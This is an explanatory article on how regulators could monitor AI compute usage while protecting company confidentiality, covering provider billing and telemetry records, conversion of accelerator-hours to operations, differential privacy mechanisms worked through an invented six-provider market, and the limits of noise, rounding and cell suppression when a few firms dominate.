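# Privacy-preserving compute monitoring: differential privacy and federated learning for regulators

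## What regulators want to know about compute, and who holds the records

Privacy-preserving compute monitoring is a set of proposed techniques that would let a government learn how much processing power goes into artificial intelligence, and for what purposes, while the companies holding the records keep most of the detail private. The tools come from official statistics and cryptography. No regulator appears to have applied them to compute records, so the evidence on how well they work comes mostly from economic statistics, finance, and the usage data that software firms collect from their products.

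Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI models. It is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip built for the simple, highly parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's H100, and an accelerator-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. A server, or node, holds several accelerators. Fast network links join nodes into a cluster, and a data centre supplies clusters with power and cooling. A compute provider is a company that runs data centres and rents out the chips or uses them itself. Its customers run workloads, which are single computing jobs such as training a model or answering users' requests.

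Most providers in this sense are cloud companies like Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, allow a wider definition that includes technology firms running AI on their own chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, insist on the wider definition, because a large developer could otherwise escape any rule by labelling its usage "internal". The wider definition is sensible because some of the leading AI firms own their data centres, and a count without them would miss much of what governments care about.

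*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for monitoring compute. Chips are easier to track than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and leave little trace. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, drawing a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A seller can refuse to supply chips, and anyone with access to the records can add up how much they are used. A handful of companies dominate key steps of chip manufacture. The paper also acknowledges that compute is a rough proxy for risk, since a small specialised system can be dangerous too.

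Governments also want information about compute because of the electricity it uses. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. They had to calculate this from equipment shipments and models of how much electricity each device uses. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US agency for energy statistics, has begun to ask the companies directly. When it announced three voluntary pilot studies in March, it had identified 196 companies running data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026).

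### Four questions

A regulator may want to know how much compute exists, how much of it is in use, and how that use divides between training and other work, chiefly experiments and running finished models. It may also want to know whether any single training run has crossed a legal threshold, and who is behind a run.

Questions about capacity and how it is divided concern totals, while questions about thresholds and identities concern individual companies. Nearly everything about the privacy methods depends on this difference, because noise that hides one company's contribution can leave a total usable but hides the answer to a question about that company. If a regulator is told that an industry used 1,010 million accelerator-hours when the true figure was 1,000 million, no sensible policy changes. But a regulator can't act on being told that a particular firm may or may not have crossed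 a threshold.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute then in Oxford, made the clearest proposal for an aggregate request. Heim and Egan (2023) wrote *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* in response to a call for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. They suggested that the Commerce Department collect from US cloud firms, every six months, the amount of compute contracted to each geographic region. This would help the department watch customers too small to trigger an individual report. A sharp rise in small-scale use by entities based in China, for instance, might mean that developers there were splitting large jobs to stay under a reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The department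 could not distinguish these explanations from a regional total alone, and Heim and Egan treat the total as an early warning that would prompt a closer look. They expect the burden to be small because providers probably track the figures already.

A request for a region's total compute sales is largely harmless when the region has thousands of customers, but if one customer buys nearly everything, the total shows roughly how much that customer spent.

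Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose reports to BIS or accredited auditors on the same twice-yearly schedule, but listing the operations each customer used. They would limit this to heavy users in places where the risk of forbidden use is high. The two proposals would have providers keep much the same records, but differ in how much providers would disclose.

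AI developers often know more than compute providers about how compute is divided between training and other work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes a metric that splits a frontier company's compute among several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models (such as coding assistants) and service to outside users. A shift towards internal use, relative to outside service, could be a sign that AI systems are doing more of the company's research. The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high because such companies probably track compute closely to control costs, though agreeing on the categories is harder. A provider that rents out chips would have to infer the type of work from hardware readings.

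The EU's AI Act already sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that such rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Regulators also want to know who is behind a run, which statistical methods cannot reveal if the provider never checked the customer's identity. Egan and Heim propose that providers verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks must, and report those that fit a high-risk profile.

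### What providers already record

A compute provider has to know what it has rented out in order to send a bill. Heim and colleagues went through the privacy policies of large and small providers, and spoke with several of them, to establish what else they keep. Their findings, which date from early 2024, come to this:

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
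|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips requested, hours in use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
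| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No; providers normally cannot look | Not applicable |

The billing record is the hardest for a customer to fake, because the customer cannot get the chips without it. It can show that someone had 20,000 accelerators of a certain type for 90 days, but not what they did with them. The cluster and node readings, together called telemetry, reveal more about the kind of work, which makes them more sensitive. Heim and colleagues warn that some of this metadata could expose details of the customer's own data. By design, the provider cannot access the customer's code and training data. A customer might one day prove selected facts about them using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides its data from the operator and can prove which program it runs.

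Ansari ranks providers' metadata and billing records as the most immediately available layer of compute monitoring, and says their main limitation is that they are incomplete. Each provider has records only of its own customers, so a customer who spreads work over four companies appears in four separate sets of records. Chips on a firm's own premises may not appear in any provider's records.

### From hours to operations

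Laws set thresholds in operations, while bills come in hours. Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for the conversion, and Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

operations = chips × seconds in use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that chips reach in practice. It is below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

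A run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation (20,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4). That is six times the European threshold and a little under two-thirds of the former American one. The bill lists the same run as 43.2 million accelerator-hours.

The number of chips and the number of seconds come straight from billing data, but utilisation usually does not. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer the figure from power consumption, though Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in simple proportion to work done. The example run comes to 4.7 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, 7.8 × 10^25 at 50%, and 1.6 × 10^26 at the theoretical maximum of 100%. A regulator holding only the bill could therefore neither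 confirm nor rule out that this customer had passed 10^26. It could rule that out for a customer with 5,000 of the same chips over the same period, at any level of utilisation.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 H100 chips would need 90 days at 34% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. This implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip; with the round 10^15 from the example above, the same chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26. A regulator who adds up reports from several companies therefore has to specify beforehand which peak speed to use, or some of the differences between companies will come from how they did the calculation. Accelerator-hours require no assumption about peak speed or utilisation, but they count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one that does several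 times the work.

The formula gives an upper limit on the size of any one job a customer ran, since the customer may have divided the chips among many. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate, in operations per second, as well as the total. A developer could keep the total at each provider below the threshold by training a model partly with one and then continuing with the next, but the rate at each would still be that of a very large run.

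### What is sensitive, and from whom

A competitor could learn a good deal from monthly compute hours. A jump in one developer's usage suggests that a big training run has started, and the split between training and service hints at what the company plans to sell. A provider's customer list, with the size of each account, would help anyone trying to poach those customers. Figures on the provider's capacity and utilization would help the other side in every price negotiation. The location and size of clusters are also sensitive for security reasons, because the models inside are worth stealing.

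Little of this is personal data. Heim and colleagues note that European privacy law protects living people and puts fewer restrictions on information about companies. The case for secrecy therefore rests mainly on contracts and commercial interest. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information as a risk of compute governance separate from the threat to personal privacy.

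Compute records most obviously need to be kept from competitors, which is hard in this industry. Google and Microsoft rent out chips, develop AI themselves and have rival developers as customers. If providers pooled their records to catch structuring (splitting work across providers to stay below a reporting threshold), they would reveal figures to one another that competition law discourages them from sharing. Heim and Egan therefore suggest that regional totals go only from industry to government.

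Customers, particularly those abroad, may distrust the government itself. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and US orders that required Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022. If a rule requires detailed records to be sent to one government, foreign customers may move to providers elsewhere.

How much information to protect is partly a political choice, and some politicians favour less protection. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a proposal in the US Congress under which the EIA would collect and publish information on existing and planned data centres, including who owns them and how much energy they use. Companies that failed to report could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The list does not include compute, but Ansari notes that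 analysts can convert estimates of energy use into approximate counts of operations. If each facility's power consumption became public, providers would be less able to keep their capacity confidential.

### Who sees the raw records

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Input privacy prevents whoever processes the information from reading it, while output privacy prevents whoever receives the result from reconstructing the information from it. A monitoring scheme may need either or both, depending on whom the companies trust with the raw records.

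A *trusted regulator* sees all the data and protects only what it publishes. Official statistics ordinarily work this way, and the EIA plans to extend the practice to data centres. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the agency on 27 November proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and would publish only aggregate results, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. It had told two senators in the spring that it planned a compulsory survey, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), but Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice on whether companies must reply. The survey covers energy rather than compute, but it is the closest thing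 to a working model, and the only privacy problem it leaves for mathematical methods to solve is output privacy.

A *trusted intermediary* reads the records and passes on only some of the information in them. The intermediary could be an accredited auditor, as in one version of the reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose. It could also be the provider. In one suggestion from Heim and colleagues, the provider would monitor its customers' usage and tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Every such scheme has a weakness that Bluemke and colleagues describe as the problem of "who watches the watchers", because oversight creates another well-informed party that could misuse what it knows. Providers have a further weakness when they and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, because both gain from a false report.

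With *no trusted party*, the companies compute the answer jointly using cryptography, and none of them sees another's records. Heim and Egan give the example of providers using a protocol called private set intersection to check customers who are close to a threshold. Each provider would learn only whether a near-threshold customer of its own was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. This arrangement requires the least trust, but it is the hardest to audit because nobody else sees the figures a company enters, so a false one can go unnoticed. It also does not by itself protect output privacy. If two providers learn their exact combined total, each can subtract its own number to get the other's.

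Three techniques recur in proposals of this kind. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one protected unit's data can change the probability of any published result, usually by adding random noise. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several parties' numbers but not the numbers themselves. Federated learning trains one model across several organisations, which share model updates but keep their raw data. Bluemke and colleagues class differential privacy as a tool for output privacy and federated learning as a tool for input privacy. Secure aggregation is also a tool for input privacy. A scheme with no trusted party will often need both types of tool.

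### An invented market

Companies keep real monthly figures by provider and customer secret, so the figures here describe an invented market. Its six providers, A to F, use 400, 250, 150, 100, 60 and 40 million accelerator-hours a month, for a total of 1,000 million. They serve 5,000 customers. Five customers use 120 million accelerator-hours each, and the other 4,995 share the remaining 400 million, about 80,000 each.

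A large customer's 120 million accelerator-hours are equivalent to about 167,000 chips running around the clock for a 30-day month. The average small customer keeps about 111 chips busy. None of the three smallest providers could serve a large customer alone, because the biggest of them, D, has only 100 million accelerator-hours to sell. At the peak speed and utilisation of the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million accelerator-hours. Each of the five large customers could complete one in under three weeks if it did nothing else, whereas the average small customer would need about seven years to complete even 10^25 operations.

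The run on 20,000 chips uses 14.4 million accelerator-hours a month, or 1.4% of the industry total. A regulator who saw only that total could not pick out the run, but in provider F's records it would be more than a third of the month's business.

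## How differential privacy protects a published total

A regulator that holds every provider's records could publish the industry's exact total, but doing so can reveal a single customer's usage. In the invented market, a rival who knew what 4,999 customers used could find the remaining customer's usage by subtraction. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small, controlled amount of randomness to the published number.

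Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to judge claims about it. The guidelines revise a draft by Near and Darais (2023), and NIST says the revisions made the language more precise. They are about data on individuals, so applying them to companies that buy compute goes beyond what they cover.

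### The definition

A mechanism M is a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a dataset and returns an output, here a published number. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one includes a particular protected unit's records and the other lacks them. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

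Including or leaving out one unit can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The rule works in both directions, since either dataset can be D₁. The factor e^ε is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose ε is 1 and there is a 10% chance that the published total falls between 1,003 and 1,004 million hours. If one customer had been left out, the chance would have been between 3.7% and 27%.

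The same factor limits what a reader can learn. If a rival thinks it equally likely that company X is or isn't among the customers, the published total at ε = 1 can raise the rival's odds to at most 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 73%. The maximum is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. At ε = 10, the guarantee therefore no longer rules out near-certainty, although a real attacker may learn much less than the maximum allows.

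### One release, step by step

The regulator first chooses the privacy unit. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important than ε, and illustrate it with a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but it may not hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. A developer that runs thousands of jobs a month would be similarly exposed if the unit were one job. In another of their examples, which is close to compute telemetry, protecting single readings from a smart electricity meter does not hide a lasting pattern such as Bitcoin mining. Here the unit will be one customer with all its jobs in the month. The regulator could choose the provider instead, but a provider is far harder to hide.

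The next step is clipping, which reduces any customer's contribution above a fixed cap, C, to C. The cap limits how much one customer can change the total. The regulator has to pick it without looking at the data, because a cap set to match the largest customer would reveal that customer's size. A cap of 1 million accelerator-hours a month, for example, equals about 1,400 chips running around the clock, or twelve times what the average small customer uses.

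The cap determines the sensitivity, which is the most that one unit can change the statistic. Adding or removing one customer changes the sum of clipped contributions by at most C, so the sensitivity is 1 million hours.

The regulator then draws a random number from the Laplace distribution and adds it to the sum. The distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and its height is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where x is the amount of noise and b is called the scale. The required scale is

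b = sensitivity / ε

Noise of this scale satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Removing one customer shifts the probability curve of the output sideways by at most C. For every b that the curve shifts, its height at any point changes by at most a factor of e. Since C is ε times b, removing one customer changes the likelihood of any output by at most a factor of e^ε.

The last step is to publish the noisy sum. The regulator can also publish the cap C, ε and the scale b, because the protection depends only on keeping the random draw secret. Readers need these figures to judge the error. Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 times b, and 95% of draws fall within 3.0 times b of zero. With C at 1 million hours and ε at 1, b is 1 million hours, so 95% of the time the noise stays within about 3 million hours, or 0.3% of a true total of 1,000 million.

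### What the cap removes

The published total is about 405 million hours, give or take 3 million for noise, while the true total is 1,000 million. Clipping counts each of the five largest customers as 1 million hours instead of 120 million, so their combined contribution falls from 600 million to 5 million. The other 4,995 customers are below the cap, so their 400 million hours are counted in full. The error from clipping is about 200 times the margin for noise, and it consists entirely of usage by the customers a regulator of advanced AI cares about most.

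Raising the cap brings them back, but the noise grows in proportion:

| Cap per customer (million hours) | Total after clipping (million hours) | 95% margin for noise at ε = 1 (million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400.5 | ±0.3 |
| 1 | 405 | ±3 |
| 10 | 450 | ±30 |
| 50 | 650 | ±150 |
| 120 | 1,000 | ±360 |

A cap of about 111 million hours gives the smallest typical (root-mean-square) error, 163 million hours, or a sixth of the true total. The regulator could have found that cap only by looking at the data. Near and Darais advise making the cap as small as possible while cutting only extreme outliers. That is sensible for coffee sales, where outliers contribute little, but in the invented compute market five outliers account for 60% of the total.

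A clipped total can still be useful if the question is about small customers, as it partly was for Heim and Egan. A figure of 405 million, accurate to within 1%, is almost exactly that group's total. The regulator would need another way to learn about the five large customers.

Counting customers avoids the problem of customer size, because each customer adds at most one to the count however many chips it uses. The sensitivity is therefore one, so at ε = 1 the 95% margin is ±3 customers. That margin hardly matters in a count of all 5,000 customers, but it makes a count of those above 100 million hours close to useless, because the true answer is five.

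### Later processing, regions and groups

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on the published number. The bound still holds if a competitor combines the number with satellite images or runs any algorithm on it. The regulator can also round the number or convert it to a count of operations.

Adjusting the noisy results can make the statistics less accurate, though. Suppose the regulator publishes totals by region and replaces any negative result with zero, since negative usage makes no sense. In a region with no usage, half the noise draws are negative and become zero, while the positive ones stay. With the noise used here, the published total for such a region is on average 0.5 million hours too high, so twenty such regions would add an average of 10 million nonexistent compute hours. Near and Darais show the same bias in population counts.

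The list of regions can also reveal information. If a region is listed only when somebody there rents chips, a new entry reveals that a customer exists, so the regulator has to fix the list in advance and publish a noisy number for every region, including the empty ones. As long as each customer belongs to a single region, every regional total can use the full ε of 1, because adding or removing a customer affects only one total. The margin is ±3 million hours in every region, which is acceptable for a region that uses 200 million hours but makes the figure useless for one that uses 2 million.

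When several releases draw on the same customer's records, their ε values add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1. Analysts call this property composition, and they call the total a privacy budget. Composition applies even when different organizations publish the releases, so two agencies with the same records would have to agree on how to share the budget.

The guarantee applies to a single unit and weakens from ε to kε for a group of k units. If an AI company rents chips through ten subsidiaries and the regulator treats each as a separate customer, a release at ε = 1 protects the company only at ε = 10. The company also gets ten caps instead of one, so it can move the total by ten times as much. Compute structuring would therefore reduce the privacy of the company that does it. To protect whole companies, the regulator would have to merge accounts with the same owner, which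 it can do only if the providers know who their customers are.

### Publishing every month

A single total soon goes out of date. If the regulator publishes one every month and keeps each customer's privacy loss for the year within ε = 1, an even split gives each release ε = 1/12, which makes the noise twelve times as large. With the cap at 1 million hours, the 95% margin grows from ±3 million to ±36 million, or 9% of the clipped total of 405 million. Comparisons between months are even less accurate because both figures are noisy. The difference between two months has a standard deviation of 24 million hours, which would hide a rise of 5%.

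The regulator could instead use ε = 1 every month and keep the small margin. This would protect what a customer did in any one month. However, as Near and Darais point out, a limit that resets monthly does not protect activity that recurs every month. Large compute customers are busy all year, so their guarantee over twelve months would be ε = 12.

Adding fresh noise to each running total, such as all hours used since January, takes more noise than necessary, because an hour used in January counts towards all twelve totals. In tree-based methods for continual release, the regulator instead computes noisy totals for blocks of one, two, four and eight months, and builds each running total from as few blocks as possible. The total to the end of July, for example, is the block for January to April, plus the block for May and June, plus July.

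Any hour of use now counts towards at most four blocks instead of twelve totals, so the noise on each block only has to be four times the basic scale. Each running total is the sum of at most three blocks. If the yearly cap is 12 million hours per customer, the standard deviation of a running total is at most 118 million hours, compared with 204 million when each total gets fresh noise. The true clipped total for the year would be about 4,860 million hours.

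Over such a short series, adding up the twelve noisy monthly figures does better still, with a standard deviation of 59 million hours by December. The tree is more accurate when there are many more steps. If a running total is updated in each of the year's 8,760 hours, the tree needs at worst about 50 times the basic noise. Adding up noisy hourly figures would give about 94 times the basic noise by the end of the year, and adding fresh noise to every total would require 8,760 times. A regulator can do without the tree for monthly figures but needs it for a continuous feed.

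### Gaussian noise and the chance of failure

Many practical systems use noise from the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. It can't satisfy the definition above for any ε, because far from the centre the curve falls so steeply that a small sideways shift can change its height by any factor. It can satisfy a relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows a small exception, δ:

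Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

The relaxation brings no benefit for a single total. With the 1-million-hour cap, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.7 million hours, compared with 1.4 million for Laplace noise. The relaxation helps when the regulator publishes many numbers that the same customer can affect. For twelve monthly totals, Laplace noise must grow with the sum of the changes one customer can cause, which is 12 million hours, while Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 3.5 million. The 95% margin on each month's figure is then about ±25 million hours with Gaussian noise, compared with ±36 million with Laplace noise.

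Near and Darais warn that δ can permit a complete failure of privacy. A method that picks one record at random from a dataset of n records and publishes it in full can satisfy the relaxed definition if δ is larger than 1/n. They describe 0.00001 as a reasonable δ in most cases when comparing guarantees. But in a market of 5,000 customers, that value would allow a method with a 5% chance of publishing some customer's complete record, because each customer's chance of exposure would be only 1 in 100,000. Gaussian noise does not fail in this way. Near and Darais recommend stating its guarantee in one of several newer variants of the definition that exclude such failures, and converting to (ε, δ) only for comparison.

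### Who adds the noise

So far the regulator has seen every record and added the noise itself, which is called the central model. In the local model, each customer adds noise to its own figure before sending it, so nobody else sees the true figure. If a small customer's true figure is 80,000 hours and it adds Laplace noise of scale 1 million, its report reveals almost nothing about that figure.

The local model is much less accurate because the total contains 5,000 random draws instead of one. Independent draws partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. It rises by a factor of about 71, from 1.4 million hours to 100 million, and the 95% margin around the clipped total of 405 million becomes roughly ±196 million. The relative error shrinks as the number of contributors grows. It would be a hundred times smaller with 50 million customers of the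 same average size, but the market for AI chips has far fewer.

Providers already know what their customers use, so those figures don't need to be hidden from them. Each of the six providers could clip its own customers' usage and add noise once to its total. If no customer used more than one provider, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 million hours. Several parties can also generate the noise jointly under encryption, which comes close to the accuracy of the central model without requiring a trusted regulator.

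### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about a customer that could be drawn just as well without that customer's records. If the published total doubles in a year, a rival may reasonably guess that a particular AI developer's usage has grown too. Near and Darais note that no method could block all such inferences and still let people learn anything from statistics.

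Differential privacy also can't hide what other sources reveal. A building permit or an electricity filing may disclose the size of a cluster, however the regulator publishes its total. Such outside knowledge does not weaken the guarantee on the noisy release, but the guarantee does not protect exact figures published from the same records. If a regulator published exact regional totals alongside a noisy industry total, the noise would serve no purpose. The guarantee also does not cover the stored records, and Near and Darais observe that a leak of the raw data would nullify it completely.

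Differential privacy does not check whether its inputs are true. If a customer or a provider reports half its real usage, the method protects the false figure just as it would the true one. Clipping limits the harm one lying customer can do, because no single report can move the total by more than the cap, but a provider that falsifies the records of a thousand customers can move it by up to a thousand times that amount.

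### Choosing and reporting ε

There is no agreed value for ε. When NIST released the final guidelines, its scientist Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always give meaningful protection.

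Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose that the publisher first decide how far an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive may rise, then convert that limit into ε. In the simplest case, a regulator might decide that a rival who is 50% sure of a sensitive fact must not become more than 60% sure. The odds may then rise from 1 to 1.5, and ε is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41. With the 1-million-hour cap, the margin on the total would be ±7.4 million hours. Officials and companies could argue about a limit of 60% much more easily than about an ε of 0.41.

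People tend to plan differential privacy deployments by looking at earlier ones. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes sessions in which practitioners used a catalogue of existing deployments to plan new ones. Most first looked for a similar deployment, then examined its ε, privacy unit and type of noise. One wanted their deployment to be among the most protective 5% or 10%, if accuracy allowed. Copying earlier settings makes them the norm without showing that they are safe, and a compute regulator would have no close precedent to copy.

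The catalogues are recent. Desfontaines keeps an informal catalogue, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main list includes only projects that publish both their parameters and their privacy unit. OpenDP announced a public registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and Howarth, Altman and colleagues proposed that NIST host it in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). They were still revising the proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

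*We Need a Standard* (2025) criticises such registries for not always labelling the privacy unit clearly. Without that label, a company cannot tell from ε alone what protection it is getting. If the monthly totals use a cap of 1 million hours and noise of the same scale, and no single job uses more than 10,000 hours, the regulator could truthfully describe the guarantee as ε = 0.01 for one job, ε = 1 for one customer in one month, or ε = 12 for one customer over a year.

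### The American ban on noise

The Census Bureau, the best-known user of differential privacy, is now giving it up. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* prohibited noise in any statistics that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The two agencies must instead rely on coarsening, such as rounding figures or using broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

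The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines replies that the bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because its earlier method, swapping details between records, had proved easy to attack. According to Desfontaines, differential privacy kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack, and the bureau chose its parameters to maximize accuracy at an acceptable level of protection rather than to provide a very strong formal guarantee.

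The objection most relevant to compute is in *An American privacy emergency*, where Dwork (2026) argues that broad categories can fail to protect businesses when there are only a few of them. Dwork's example uses breweries and bottling companies, but the same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose two regions each have one company that trains models and one that only serves users. The training company in the first region and the serving company in the second are foreign-owned. A regulator publishes exact totals for each region, each type of work and foreign-owned companies. Every total combines two companies, but anyone can add the first region's total to the foreign-owned total, subtract the total for serving users, and halve the result to get the first region's training company's exact usage. Adding noise to each total would have made that answer uncertain.

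The order directly affects company data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which surveys businesses, had researched adding noise and was about to adopt it when the order arrived. It has switched to aggregation and rounding, and says this lets it publish more data while keeping survey responses confidential. The Census Bureau already protected most of its economic indicators by withholding figures, so the order changes little for those.

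The order applies only to these two agencies. It does not cover BIS, the export-control bureau in the same department, or the EIA, which is part of the Department of Energy, so either could still add noise to a published total of compute or electricity use.

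## Why totals from a few very unequal companies are hard to protect

A cloud company may want the same protection that the regulator has so far given to customers. In the invented market, the regulator would then have to hide one of six providers instead of one of 5,000 customers, and the largest provider accounts for 40% of the total.

### Hiding one provider out of six

The Laplace mechanism works as before, except that the cap now applies to a provider's whole monthly usage. Without looking at the data, the regulator picks a figure that no provider is likely to exceed, say 500 million accelerator-hours. Provider A, the largest, uses 400 million, so clipping removes nothing. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 500 million hours and a 95% margin of ±1,500 million. The true total is only 1,000 million, so about one published total in fifteen would be negative.

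Even the best possible cap, about 217 million hours, leaves a typical error of 375 million.

Raising ε to 10 shrinks the margin to ±150 million hours, which might be accurate enough to track growth over several years. But the guarantee then allows one provider's presence to make a result up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. That is the limit for a provider at the cap, and smaller providers get more protection. With noise of scale 50 million, removing a provider that uses x million hours changes the likelihood of any result by at most a factor of e^(x/50). The noise hides provider F fairly well, because its 40 million hours give a factor of 2.2, but it hardly hides provider A, whose factor is about 3,000.

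### Why better noise does not help

Laplace noise is not the best choice for every purpose, so a cleverer distribution might seem to offer a way out. The definition of differential privacy rules this out. Without provider A, the true total falls from 1,000 million hours to 600 million. Suppose some method publishes a figure within 200 million of the truth with probability at least p, whichever of these totals is the true one. With A in the data, the figure falls between 800 and 1,200 million with probability at least p. Without A, it falls between 400 and 800 million with probability at least p, which leaves at most 1 − p for the higher range. Since the two datasets are neighbours, the probabilities of landing in the higher range can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Therefore p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), or

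p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, no method can come within 200 million hours more than 73% of the time. The Laplace noise above does so only 33% of the time. To be that accurate 95% of the time, a method needs an ε of at least 2.9, which lets a rival who began with even odds become 95% sure whether A is in the data. Gaussian noise faces nearly the same limit, because its small exception δ adds at most δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

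The conflict arises because A is so large. A total accurate enough to show whether 400 million hours are missing also shows whether A is missing. But an average small customer changes the total by 0.008%, so a method can hide that customer and still give an accurate total.

The regulator therefore has to either publish less or promise the large providers weaker protection than differential privacy would give. Statistical agencies have done both for decades, because a single factory or hospital often employs most of a county's workers in its industry.

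### Publishing less

The simplest form of coarsening is rounding. The regulator could round the industry total to the nearest 100 million hours and publish 1,000 million. Readers would learn that the true figure is between 950 and 1,050 million. Even a rival who knew the usage of the other five providers could only place A between 350 and 450 million. For a single number, the rounded total is about as informative as the noisy total at ε = 10 and much easier to explain. But rounding sets no limit on what readers can deduce by combining several coarse tables, as in Dwork's example of overlapping exact totals.

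Agencies can also withhold a figure altogether, which they call cell suppression, a cell being one entry in a table. They need a rule for deciding which cells are too revealing, and a common one is the p% rule. An agency withholds a cell if

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution

The rule assumes that the most dangerous reader is the second-largest company, which can subtract its own figure from the total. That leaves the largest company's figure plus those of the remaining companies. Only the remaining companies' figures then obscure the largest company's, so the rule requires that together they be large enough to obscure it.

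The national total in the invented market passes easily at p = 15. Subtracting A's 400 million hours and B's 250 million from the total leaves 350 million, while 15% of A's usage is 60 million. In a region where three providers use 90, 6 and 4 million hours, the remainder is 4 million, well below 15% of the largest provider's 90 million, or 13.5 million, so the regulator has to withhold that region's total. Otherwise the provider with 6 million hours could subtract its own figure from the total of 100 million and conclude that the largest uses at most 94 million, within 5% of the true figure.

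Withholding one cell is rarely enough. If the other two regions use 500 and 400 million hours, anyone can recover the missing 100 million by subtracting them from the national total. The regulator has to withhold a second region's figure, even though it passes the rule.

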